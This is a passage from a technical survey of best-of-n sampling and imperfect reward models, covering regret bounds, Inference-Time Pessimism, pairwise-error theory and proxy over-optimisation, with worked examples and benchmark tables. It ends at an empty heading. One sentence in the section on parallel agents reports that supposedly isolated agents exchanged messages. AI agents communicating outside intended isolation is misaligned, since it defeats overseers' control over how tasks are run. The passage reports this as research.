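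General measures of variety are poor substitutes for pass@n. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared models after different versions of reinforcement learning on programming problems and found that entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, did not correlate with pass@100. Entropy also need not match how varied a model's answers look. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a model that splits its probability evenly between two near-synonyms and then continues in almost the same way, so its answers look alike.

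### When the draws or their number depend on earlier results

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) lists the conditions under which the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution: the samples are independent given the problem's success rate, every sample has the same success rate, and the number of samples is fixed. Many practical systems deliberately violate at least one of them.

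When a system stops at the first accepted answer, the number of draws varies. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, this stopping rule matched the success rate of a fixed plan while using 5–25% less of the budget. One draw still doesn't affect the content of the next, but the share of right answers in a run now overstates the model's success rate on average. If a model succeeds 20% of the time and we always stop at the first right answer, that share averages 40%. Singh and Singh treat sampling that adapts to outcomes as a separate case, which their results for a fixed number of draws do not cover.

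Meir and colleagues exploit the dependence across problems to solve more of them within a fixed budget. Their method tries each unsolved problem once, then moves on, since a failure suggests that the problem is hard. In the two-task example, working on each problem until it is solved takes 4.1 attempts per solution, while switching problems after every attempt takes 2.9. They prove that switching after every attempt is optimal for any spread of difficulty, assuming a very large pool of problems. The advantage is greatest when the power-law exponent is below one, because the average number of attempts needed to solve a random problem is then infinite.

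Using differently worded prompts from a list prepared in advance keeps the draws independent, but each prompt has its own success rate. If five prompts have a 10% success rate and five have a 30% rate, the chance that at least one of ten draws succeeds, using each prompt once, is 90.1%. This is slightly more than the 89.3% for ten prompts with a 20% rate.

Showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a different one makes the draws dependent. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time, a popular wrong answer 60%, and another wrong answer 20%. Two independent draws include the right answer with probability 36%. If the second draw avoids the first answer and otherwise keeps the same proportions, the probability rises to 55%. The gain depends on the model following the instruction without getting worse at the task.

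Deleting duplicates after ten draws reduces the number of checks but doesn't change how often the pool contains a right answer. Drawing until the pool has three different answers can change that. In the example above, such a pool always includes the right answer, compared with 49% of the time for three ordinary draws, but filling it takes 7.7 draws on average. A theory that counts only the three distinct answers would therefore greatly understate how many draws the method needs.

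When agents share files or an environment, one may leave a working fix that the others copy, or it may break the program for all of them. If each of ten agents succeeds 20% of the time and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. Without independence, the chance can be anything from 20%, if the agents all succeed or fail together, to 100%, if their successes overlap as little as possible. Starting agents separately does not guarantee independence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated parallel agents had exchanged messages.

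## How much does an imperfect reward model cost?

Independent draws may well include a good answer, but best-of-n returns it only if the reward model scores it highest. Huang and colleagues calculate how much true reward best-of-n can lose when the reward model is accurate on average but sometimes wrong.

### The framework

The analysis covers one prompt at a time and uses four quantities:

- Computation is the number of queries, n. In this "sample-and-evaluate" framework, a method cannot look inside either model. Besides an answer and its score, each query returns the probability that the base model gave that answer.
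- The error ε is the root-mean-square difference between score and true reward, averaged over the base model's own answers. If scores and true rewards are both pass or fail, ε² is the share of wrong verdicts. An evaluator that misjudges 1% of answers has ε = 0.1, and ε = 0.01 means one wrong verdict in 10,000.
- The coverage coefficient C compares the base model with a policy that gives good answers. For each answer, divide its probability under the comparison policy by its probability under the base model, then average this ratio over the comparison policy's answers. If the base model is right 10% of the time and the comparison policy is the same model with its wrong answers removed, C is 10.
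- Regret is the comparison policy's average true reward minus the method's.

### The bound for best-of-n

If R is the largest possible reward, the regret of best-of-n is at most

R × C × log(R/ε) / n + ε × √n

up to constant factors, provided that n is at least of the order of C × log(R/ε). The first term is the cost of searching too little, and it shrinks as the pool grows. The second is the cost of over-optimisation, and it grows with the pool.

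The over-optimisation term takes two steps to derive:

1. Best-of-n can return an answer only if it has drawn it. The chance of drawing a given answer at least once in n attempts is at most n times its base probability, so selection makes no answer more than n times as likely.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a method with this property has an average error of at most ε√n on the answers it returns.

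The search term comes from the same accept-or-reject argument as the coverage guarantee for a known reward, with the score replacing the true reward. Some of the comparison policy's answers are too rare in the pool to imitate, which causes a loss of about R × C × log(R/ε) / n.

The table sets all constants to one and uses R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01.

| n | Search term | Over-optimisation term | Bound on regret |
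|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | above 1 |

The bound is lowest near n = 440, at about 0.31. At n = 10,000 it is useless, because regret can never exceed 1 on this scale. With ε = 0.1, the bound is above 1 for every n. The true constants are not one, so the table shows the shape of the trade-off but can't be used to choose a sample size.

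Huang and colleagues show with a problem of only three answers that the over-optimisation term is not an artefact of the proof. For n = 440, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, their construction looks like this:

- A worthless answer makes up about 90% of draws and correctly scores 0.
- A perfect answer makes up 10% of draws and scores 0.98 instead of 1.
- A flawed answer appears once in 880 draws. Its true reward is 0.79, but it scores 1.

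Best-of-440 has a 39% chance of drawing the flawed answer and returns it whenever it does, so it loses about 0.08 on average. With more draws, the loss in this problem levels off at 0.21. The bound keeps growing because it covers the worst problem for each n. At n = 10,000, the same ε allows a problem where a worthless answer appears once in 20,000 draws and scores 1. Best-of-10,000 loses 0.39 on average in that problem.

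### The best that any method can do

No method can avoid all loss from reward-model errors. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, there is a problem on which the method's regret is at least ε√C/4. For C = 16 and ε = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.01.

The proof uses a reward model that gives every answer the same score, so it offers no guidance. If the method's answer distribution is far from the base model's, the base model may have a higher true reward than the method, and if it is close, a policy further away may. Both cases are compatible with an error of ε, and the method has no information to distinguish them.

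Best-of-n does not reach this limit in general. At the best choice of n, its regret bound is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, while the limit for any method is proportional to ε. Making the reward model ten times as accurate therefore lowers the limit by a factor of 10, but lowers the bound for best-of-n by a factor of only about 4.6. Huang and colleagues also prove that for every n there is a problem with a small coverage coefficient on which best-of-n has a regret of at least order ε^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms.

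The hard problem in this theorem may differ for each n, so C and ε alone are not enough to choose an n that is safe for all problems. The theorem does not rule out finding a good n by trial on a particular task.

The difficulty is that n controls both how widely best-of-n searches and how strongly it selects.

### When best-of-n catches up

Best-of-n does better under a stricter condition called uniform coverage. The uniform coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the base model, whereas C is the average ratio. If the largest ratio is also 10, the search term falls exponentially, as e^(−n/10). With the constants again set to one and ε = 0.01, the bound is lowest near n = 50, at about 0.08. The bound for best-of-n then scales with ε as well as any method's can, apart from logarithmic factors.

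Tasks with only right and wrong answers can meet this condition easily. If the comparison policy is the base model with its wrong answers removed, every right answer becomes more likely by the same factor, so the maximum factor equals the average. The two coefficients are also equal if the comparison policy always returns one fixed answer. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) studies this case for methods that may submit several answers.

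Uniform coverage is much less plausible for long texts whose quality varies by degrees, because small differences in probability multiply over many tokens. Suppose that at each position the base model chooses between two words with equal probability, and the comparison policy prefers one of them 55% to 45%. The preferred word is then 1.1 times as likely under the comparison policy as under the base model. Over 100 words, the average coefficient C is only 2.7, but the maximum ratio is 1.1^100, or about 14,000. Sriraman and Block also consider a bounded maximum ratio unlikely for long answers unless rewards are binary.

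Average coverage is also a strong assumption for long texts. At 1,000 words, C in this example is about 21,000. The maximum ratio then has 42 digits, so the average condition is still far weaker, but a bound that requires n to exceed C is impractical for most uses.

### Inference-Time Pessimism

Huang and colleagues propose a method, Inference-Time Pessimism, that separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. A second parameter, β, controls the strength. The method has five steps:

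1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find a threshold λ such that the average of (score − λ)/β over the pool is exactly 1, counting answers below the threshold as zero. This value is an answer's weight.
3. Draw a second batch of n answers and go through them in order.
4. Accept an answer with probability (score − λ)/(R − λ) if it scores above the threshold, and reject it otherwise.
5. Return the first accepted answer. If the method accepts none, return one more draw from the base model.

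Suppose the first batch has four answers with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, R is 1 and β is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.5. The two lower answers get weight 0, the third gets weight 1 and the fourth gets weight 3. If the same four answers appear in the second batch, the method accepts the third with probability 20% and the fourth with probability 60%. The fourth answer becomes more likely than before but not certain, whereas best-of-4 would always pick it from these four.

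The guarantee does not decay with n because β limits how much selection can favour any answer. The largest possible weight is (R − λ)/β, which is at most about R/β. A rare and badly overrated answer can become at most that many times as likely, however many answers the method draws. In best-of-n, the corresponding limit is n.

The weights are the ones that maximise the average score minus β times a penalty, the chi-squared divergence from the base model. This divergence equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the method's own coverage coefficient. C also limits how far the method can amplify the reward model's errors, so the penalty grows where large errors are possible. The method is pessimistic in the sense that it maximises something close to a lower bound on the true reward.

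The more common KL penalty gives weights that grow exponentially with the score. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these weights can raise one answer's probability relative to another's by a factor of up to about 22,000. Huang and colleagues note that simulating the resulting distribution by rejection can take an exponential number of draws, and that the distribution can fail to reach the optimal regret whatever the value of β.

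The regret of Inference-Time Pessimism is at most

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

up to constant factors, once n is large enough. The second term is the cost of selecting too cautiously, and the third is the cost of trusting the scores too much. The best β is about ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal and matches the limit for any method up to a constant.

In the earlier example, with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best β is about 0.003 and the bound is about 0.09. Reaching this bound requires an n of about 3,300 if all constants are one. The bound for best-of-n is 0.31 at n = 440 and rises to 0.59 at n = 3,300. Some of the extra draws are unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that with fewer than about 1/ε draws, every method has a regret of order 1/n on some problem, again ignoring logarithms.

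Performance can fall as n grows, even though the method is called "scaling-monotonic". If the method starts out better than its guarantee, it may get worse, but never worse than the guarantee allows.

### What happened in experiments

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on grade-school problems from GSM8K, competition problems from MATH, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They used small base models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt they generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew random subsets from these.

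The table shows results for Mistral-7B with a budget of 8,192 answers. The figures are relative changes in accuracy compared with a single draw.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | +4.2% | −12.1% | +10.3% | −20.1% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +25.4% | +22.5% | +46.2% | +47.5% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +57.3% | +58.3% | +129.6% | +133.1% |
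| ARMO-RM (8B) | +53.2% | +63.7% | +91.4% | +102.1% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 was less accurate than a single draw, and pessimism avoided this loss of accuracy. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did better even at n = 8,192.

Results were similar for the other base models. Huang and colleagues report 44 combinations of base model, task and reward model at this budget. Pessimism had the higher average in 28, best-of-n had it in 15, and one was a tie. With OASST, pessimism was ahead in ten of eleven combinations and tied in the other. With ARMO-RM, best-of-n was ahead in seven of eleven. Many of the differences are smaller than the standard errors.

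This comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each combination but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They found that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed about as well as pessimism. Sriraman and Block interpret the same experiments as showing that best-of-n, once n was tuned, mostly achieved better results than pessimism or needed fewer samples.

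The theory predicts a near-tie on all three tasks because their answers are either right or wrong. This makes the average and uniform coverage coefficients equal, so best-of-n should be close to optimal. The experiments support the claim that pessimism protects against an n that is too large, but they hardly test the claim that it beats best-of-n with the best n. Testing that claim properly requires graded rewards. Huang and colleagues tried one such task, AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4o-mini judged chat replies, but with 128 prompts and five repetitions the results were too noisy to separate the methods.

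They also looked at why a good reward model can make best-of-n safe. They plotted ARMO-RM's scores for Gemma-2-2B's answers to one GSM8K problem. The highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring right one, so best-of-n would always succeed on this problem with enough draws. Overrating a single wrong answer can make best-of-n fail, but underrating wrong answers does no harm. Mean squared error doesn't capture this difference because it treats scores that are too high and too low the same way.

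*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tested Inference-Time Pessimism with the same four reward models and up to 1,024 draws. The method again avoided the decline seen with best-of-n, but its accuracy levelled off early, so it missed gains where the reward model was reliable. Hsu, Lei and Chen argue that which method is better depends on both the average error and how scores are distributed near the top, and they adjust the strength of selection for each prompt.

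Hsu and colleagues' result may understate how well the original method works. Their formula for it makes an answer's weight proportional to its score, without subtracting a threshold. In the four-answer example, this would favour the answer scoring 0.8 over the one scoring 0.6 by a factor of 1.3, whereas the original weights favour it by a factor of 3. If the experiments used the formula as written, some of the early levelling-off comes from this weaker selection.

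### What the framework still idealises

The theorems assume independent draws, but only the search term in the best-of-n bound needs this assumption. The over-optimisation term holds even for dependent draws, as long as each one individually follows the base model's distribution, because the chance that an answer appears in the pool is still at most n times its base probability. The search term can fail completely without independence, for example if all n draws are copies of the first. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a later analysis of pessimistic selection, also assumes independence and proves that the method strictly improves on best-of-n when true rewards follow a bell curve.

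The error ε is also specific to one reward model and one base model. Suppose a reward model's only mistake is to give the top score to a worthless answer that the base model produces once in 10,000 draws, so ε is 0.01. If further training makes the base model produce this answer once in 100 draws, ε rises to 0.1, even though the reward model has not changed.

Rare answers are hard to account for even if nothing changes, because ε averages over typical ones. A test on 1,000 labelled draws would miss the same worthless answer 90% of the time, and the reward model would look perfect. Best-of-10,000 would return that answer 63% of the time. Aminian and colleagues use the largest error on any answer instead of the average. Their bound for best-of-n stays finite as n grows because, if no score is off by more than δ, the returned answer is at most 2δ worse than the best one in the pool. But establishing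 δ would require checking the rare answers that an ordinary test misses.

The right n for best-of-n and the right β for pessimism both depend on C and ε, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. C and ε also vary between prompts, so a setting that works on average may be wrong for a particular prompt. Pessimism is less sensitive to a bad setting. In the running example, choosing β ten times too large or too small raises its bound from 0.09 to 0.35. Choosing n ten times too large raises the bound for best-of-n from 0.31 to 0.67, and choosing it ten times too small makes the bound useless.

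Finally, the framework assumes that the true reward is a number that the reward model is meant to match. This is reasonable for the correctness of a mathematical answer, but preferences between chat replies only rank the replies. Sriraman and Block object that squared error is then a poor measure of the reward model's quality, because doubling every score changes the error but not which answer best-of-n selects.

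## Does the verdict on best-of-n depend on how error is measured?

Sriraman and Block object to squared error because best-of-n and human comparisons depend only on the order of answers, not on the scale of their scores. They judge a reward model by how often it puts two answers in the wrong order, and a method by its win rate. Under these measures, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, whereas Huang and colleagues found it suboptimal for average true reward.

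### Pairwise error

Draw two answers y and y′ independently from the base model. For any reward function r, let φ_r(y, y′) be 1 if y has the higher reward, 0 if y′ does, and ½ if they tie. With r̂ for the reward model and r* for the true reward, the pairwise error is

ε_pw = average of |φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r*(y, y′)|

A reversed order counts as 1, and a tie under only one of the two functions counts as ½.

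Pairwise error and squared error can each be small when the other is large. Multiplying the true reward by a large constant gives a reward model with zero pairwise error and a huge squared error. Sriraman and Block also construct the opposite case. Suppose 10% of answers have a true reward of 1, the rest have rewards spread between 0 and 0.005, and the reward model randomly adds or subtracts 0.01. The root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but the pairwise error is about 20%. In nearly all of the misranked pairs, the two answers are almost equally bad.

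### The guarantee for win rate

The theory also needs a measure of how far the comparison policy is from the base model. Let w(y) be the ratio of an answer's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the base model. For a number M, the E_M-divergence is

E_M = average over base-model answers of max(w(y) − M, 0)

E_M is the part of the comparison policy's probability that a method cannot reproduce if it makes no answer more than M times as likely as the base model does. For example, an answer with probability 3% under the comparison policy and 0.01% under the base model adds 2 percentage points to E_100. The same answer adds all 3 points to the coverage profile at 100, which is never smaller than E_100.

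Theorem 3 of Sriraman and Block bounds the regret of best-of-n in win rate, up to a constant factor, by

n × ε_pw × log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = n / log(1/ε_pw)

The main step of the proof concerns the first term:

1. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as the base model does.
2. The win rate compares the selected answer with a fresh draw from the base model. For two ordinary draws, the reward model and the true reward disagree by ε_pw on average.
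3. Selection changes the distribution of only one answer in the pair, so the average disagreement grows at most n-fold, to n × ε_pw.

The second term accounts for searching too little and comes from the same accept-or-reject argument as before. Adding up the steps of the proof gives a bound with explicit constants, E_M + (n + M) × ε_pw + ½e^(−n/M), for every M ≥ 1.

Suppose the pairwise error is 0.001 and the comparison policy is the base model restricted to its best tenth of answers. This policy has a win rate of 95%, and E_10 is zero. At n = 40 the bound on regret is 0.059, so best-of-40 wins at least 89% of comparisons. At n = 1,000 the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee.

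Theorem 4 shows that no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee than tuned best-of-n, although another method may do better on a particular problem. For any method and any ε below ½, there is a problem with pairwise error at most ε on which its regret is at least one sixth of the smallest value of M × ε + E_M. In the proof, the reward model gives every answer the same score, and the only good answers are a small group that the method rarely returns. The proof also assumes that no single answer has positive probability, which is nearly true of long texts but false for short factual answers.

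Sriraman and Block show that the number of draws is also close to the minimum. If 1% of answers are good and the rest are equally bad, any method, even with a perfect reward model, needs about 390 draws to come within one percentage point of the win rate of a policy that always returns a good answer.

### Why the two verdicts are compatible

Suppose the base model's best 1% of answers have a true reward of 100, the next 1% have a reward of 1, and all others have less than 1. The reward model ranks everything correctly except that it swaps the top two groups, so its pairwise error is 0.0002. Best-of-1,000 then almost always returns an answer with a reward of 1.

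| Method | Average true reward | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Always return one of the best 1% | 100 | 99.5% |
| Best-of-1,000 | about 1 | 98.5% |

Best-of-n loses 99% of the available reward but only one percentage point of win rate. The problem does show up in squared error, because the root-mean-square error is 14% of the maximum reward. With a coverage coefficient of 100, that error is too large for Huang and colleagues' bounds to guarantee anything. Whether this reward model counts as accurate, and whether the loss matters, therefore depends on which of the two theories is used.

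Squared error also gives little weight to small errors, which helps explain why best-of-n falls short of the ideal rate under that measure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.01, an answer overrated by 1 can appear at most once in 10,000 draws. If it always displaces a perfect answer, best-of-100 returns it 1% of the time and loses 0.01 on average. An answer overrated by 0.2 can appear once in 400 draws, so best-of-100 returns it 22% of the time and loses 0.044 on average. Pairwise error depends only on how answers are ordered, so a small error that reverses a pair counts as much as a large one.

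The two targets are equivalent if every answer is either right or wrong, so the dispute concerns only graded rewards. With right-or-wrong answers, the win rate against the base model is ½ plus half the gain in accuracy, so regret in win rate is half of regret in accuracy.

### The case for expected reward

Win rate suits tasks where people can only say which answer they prefer, such as creative writing or casual chat, and expected reward suits those where the size of a difference matters and can be measured, as with a program's running time or the money a plan saves.

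There is a good case for using expected reward even when nobody has measured reward numerically. Suppose one method gives slightly better replies 95% of the time and dangerous medical advice the other 5%, while another gives slightly better replies 90% of the time and slightly worse ones the other 10%. The first has the higher win rate, but most people would choose the second. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that consistent preferences between gambles determine a numerical scale, up to the choice of zero and unit. If the training data contain only an ordering, that may be because developers asked people to compare single answers, not to choose between gambles.

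Ordinary comparisons can also give some information about the size of reward differences. If raters prefer A to B 99% of the time and B to C 55% of the time, the first gap is larger under the Bradley–Terry model. Sriraman and Block note that the number of comparisons needed to fit this model can grow exponentially with the largest reward. The percentages also measure how reliably raters agree, which can differ from how much is at stake. For example, nearly everyone may prefer the reply without a spelling mistake, even if the mistake matters little.

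Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a small loss of expected reward. For any method, they construct problems in which the pairwise error and E_M are arbitrarily small and the loss is arbitrarily large. Their proof requires rewards with no upper limit, but in the example with the swapped groups, rewards are limited to 100 and the loss is still 99% of the available reward.

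Win rate also depends on the opponent. In the same example, suppose the comparison model draws from the base model's best 2% of answers. A model that always returns one of the best 1% wins 75% of comparisons and best-of-1,000 wins 25%, so the loss grows from one percentage point to 50.

Sriraman and Block cover other opponents by multiplying the error term by L, the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the opponent to its probability under the base model. Here L is 50. For long texts and a strong opponent such as GPT-4, L could be extremely large. They reject a similar limit on the comparison policy as unrealistic for long answers, but suggest that a weaker condition might replace L.

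These objections matter most where a few answers are far worse or far better than the rest, as in medical advice. For everyday chat, win rate has a practical advantage because developers can estimate pairwise error from new human comparisons, while checking squared error requires reward values that nobody has measured.

### Picking at random from the top

Over-optimisation can still occur under the new measures, because n × ε_pw grows with n. Sriraman and Block prevent this with a variant that draws n answers, ranks them by score, and returns one at random from the top 1/M. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, the user receives one of the 100 highest-scoring answers. No answer is more than M times as likely to be returned as it would be in a single draw from the model, however large n is.

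The regret is at most of order E_M + M × ε_pw + 1/n. In the earlier example, with a pairwise error of 0.001 and the best tenth as comparison policy, the steps of the proofs give these bounds:

| n | Best-of-n | Random choice from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.059 | 0.044 |
| 200 | 0.21 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | above 1 | 0.021 |

The random choice can also raise expected reward. In the example with the swapped groups, choosing at random from the top 2% of a large pool returns one of the best answers half the time, so the average reward is about 50, compared with about 1 for best-of-n. The variant still requires a good choice of M, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method where a decline at large n is not a concern.

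They also prove that the variant can beat Inference-Time Pessimism, the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues, by any chosen factor in win-rate regret. Their proof uses problems with three answers, such as this one:

| Answer | Base probability | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9.9% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Overrated | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |

Choosing at random from the top tenth returns the overrated answer 1% of the time and wins 94% of comparisons. Inference-Time Pessimism, which weights answers by how far their scores exceed a threshold, returns the overrated answer 9% of the time and wins 86% of comparisons, even with the best setting.

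This failure comes from the numerical gap between the scores. Inference-Time Pessimism can return the overrated answer only about 1% of the time if we first replace each score with its rank among base-model answers. But if the rare answer really were ten times as good as the common one, returning it nine times as often would be an advantage. Which method is better depends on whether the gaps between scores reflect real differences in quality.

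### Worst-case error and soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n picks an answer from the pool at random, favoring those with higher scores. The probability of choosing an answer is proportional to e^(b × score), where b sets how strongly the method favors high scores. At b = 0 the method is an ordinary draw, and as b grows it approaches best-of-n.

Aminian and colleagues analyse it with an error measure that depends on b:

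(1/b) × log(average of e^(b × squared difference between score and true reward))

This measure is the mean squared error when b is near zero and the largest squared error on any answer when b is very large, so rare mistakes count for more when selection is stronger. If the only mistake is a worthless answer that appears once in 10,000 draws and scores 1 instead of 0, the measure is 0.0001 for b near 0, 0.003 for b = 5, 0.12 for b = 10 and 0.54 for b = 20.

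Their regret bound balances this error against a term proportional to 1/b, which reflects the loss from selecting too weakly. The bound for soft best-of-n can therefore be lower than the one for best-of-n. But a lower upper bound does not prove that the method does better, and both bounds can be far from the actual regret. Suppose perfect answers make up 10% of draws and score 0.98, the worthless answer above scores 1, and all other answers are worthless and score 0. With a very large pool, best-of-n almost always returns the overrated answer, while soft best-of-n with b = 10 returns a perfect one 99.8% of the time. The theorem cannot establish this success because its error term contains the square root of one over the chance of drawing a top-scoring answer. That square root is 100 here, so the bound is far above 1.

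Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n with the small model Olmo-2 1B on AttaQ, a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They used a language model as a judge in place of the true reward. With a weak reward model, performance fell at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline. This supports the general idea, although the judge may share some of the reward model's errors.

### Errors in unfamiliar directions

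*From Curiosity to Caution* assumes that the reward model's errors have a particular structure instead of assuming the worst case. It models each answer as a list of numerical features that follow a bell curve. The true reward is a weighted sum of some of these features. The reward model weights those features correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant, unfamiliar ones.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward and τ that of the error. Best-of-n's average true reward is 1/√(1 + τ²/σ²) times what a perfect selector would get from the same pool. If σ and τ are both 1, this ratio is 71%. As n rises from 16 to 1,000, best-of-n's average true reward rises from 1.25 to 2.29, while its shortfall from the perfect selector grows from 0.52 to 0.95.

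The pairwise error in this example is 25%, so the term n × ε_pw exceeds 1 for any n above 4. Best-of-n still keeps improving, because the errors are spread over all answers rather than concentrated in a few rare ones. The model therefore explains why the gap to the best answer in the pool widens as n grows, but not why true reward sometimes falls.

Pessimistic selection subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score. If it measures the unfamiliar part of an answer accurately and the penalty is large enough, its shortfall has a limit that does not depend on n. With one unfamiliar feature and the numbers above, the limit is 0.80, and the shortfall of best-of-n exceeds it once n is above about 200.

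To estimate how unfamiliar an answer is, the method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network's prediction error on a new answer is the penalty. The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the OASST reward model and up to 512 draws. The network was trained only on grade-school problems from GSM8K. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

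| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the reward model's score with the penalty beat best-of-n, even at the n where best-of-n did best. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty worked better without the reward model, so the theory's assumption that the reward model gets the relevant features right looks doubtful there.

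Some of the gain may come from formatting. BigBench-Hard contains many multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, so an accuracy of 1.7% is far below guessing and suggests that the grader rejected many answers because of their format. In one example from the paper, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and did not follow the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A penalty that favours familiar-looking answers would raise measured accuracy in such cases even if it could not distinguish sound reasoning from unsound.

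## How do gains grow when a proxy is optimised harder?

This literature often calls the reward model a proxy, because best-of-n maximises it in place of the true reward. Worst-case regret bounds allow the proxy's errors to fall wherever they do the most damage. Other theories assume a particular shape for rewards and errors, and can then predict how much true reward best-of-n gains at each n. Depending on the assumed shape, the predicted gain keeps rising with n, levels off, or rises and then falls back to zero.

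### Gaussian rewards

The simplest assumption is that the true rewards of a base model's answers follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The chance that a draw lies more than x standard deviations above the average then falls roughly like e^(−x²/2). The best of n draws tends to lie where this chance is about 1/n, which gives x ≈ √(2 log n). *From Curiosity to Caution* notes that the expected gain with a perfect evaluator never exceeds this value and approaches it as n grows.

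| n | √(2 log n) | Exact expected gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 draws adds only 0.61 standard deviations to the gain. The approximation is poor at small n, overstating the gain by a third at n = 16.

### Correlation as an exchange rate

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, extend this model to an imperfect evaluator. They assume that score and true reward are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The gain follows in three steps:

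1. The true reward equals ρ times the score plus noise that is independent of the score.
2. Best-of-n looks only at scores, so the noise in the selected answer is zero on average.
3. The expected true reward is therefore ρ times the expected highest score, or about ρ√(2 log n).

An evaluator with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 gives half the gain of a perfect evaluator at every n. For general ρ, matching the gain of a perfect evaluator with n draws takes n′ draws, where ρ√(2 log n′) = √(2 log n). This gives n′ = n^(1/ρ²), so for n = 16 and ρ = 0.5, n′ is 65,536.

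The √(2 log n) approximation is inaccurate at small n, and the formula magnifies the error. The last column below uses exact expected maxima instead, again for ρ = 0.5.

| Draws with a perfect evaluator | n^(1/ρ²) | Exact requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | about 31 |
| 8 | 4,096 | about 270 |
| 16 | 65,536 | about 2,900 |

In simulations at these three sizes, Reddy M and Karmakar found that the formula overstated the required number of draws by 8 to 24 times, while the exact calculation was off by at most 3.4%. Even 2,900 draws would be a large increase from 16.

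### Why a correlation of 0.5 can deliver less than half

Reddy M and Karmakar also tested the exchange rate on non-Gaussian rewards. Each of 120 tasks had a hidden program in a small language with about ten billion possible programs. A candidate program's true reward was the share of 16 test inputs on which its output was correct, so running it gave its exact reward. The weaker evaluator was a linear model that scored programs without running them.

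This evaluator's correlation with the true reward was about 0.50, but at n = 4,096 it achieved only about 0.32 of the perfect evaluator's value. The fraction achieved was lower than the correlation on 76% of tasks. A stronger evaluator, with a correlation of about 0.77, achieved 0.59.

The Gaussian proof requires the average true reward to rise linearly with the score, even at the highest scores. The structure of the weaker evaluator's errors broke this linear relationship. In a smaller version of the test, the linear model used only a program's length and its counts of tokens and adjacent token pairs. It therefore gives the same score to "double, add 1, double, double" and "double, double, add 1, double", although the first turns x into 8x + 4 and the second into 8x + 2. Drawing more programs with the favoured tokens and pairs raises the best score, but does not improve the evaluator's ability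 to identify which of them have the right order.

The overall correlation between proxy score and true reward barely changes when the proxy fails only among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose that the average true reward follows the Gaussian line for ρ = 0.5 up to a score of 2.3 standard deviations and is flat above that. Only 1% of answers score that high, so the correlation drops slightly, from 0.500 to 0.495. But best-of-4,096 almost always returns one of those answers, so the proxy's share of the perfect evaluator's gain falls from 0.50 to 0.32. The measured curve for the weaker evaluator did flatten in this way, with an average true reward of 0.191 at n = 256 and 0.184 at n = 4,096, a difference within the noise.

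Predictions based on correlation can also be too low. When Reddy M and Karmakar used language models to judge Python programs, one judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, yet it achieved 0.74 of the perfect evaluator's value at n = 32. The judge gave many programs similar scores, which lowers ordinary correlation even if the best programs still rank highest. A version of the theory based on ranks predicted the judge's performance on individual problems with a median error of 4 percentage points, compared with 79 for ordinary correlation, but the comparison covered only 21 problems. On the hidden-program tasks, the rank-based version was still off by 14 points. It still assumes that ranks are related as they would be for Gaussian variables, and a model with no information about token order violates that assumption too.

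### The 2022 over-optimisation curves

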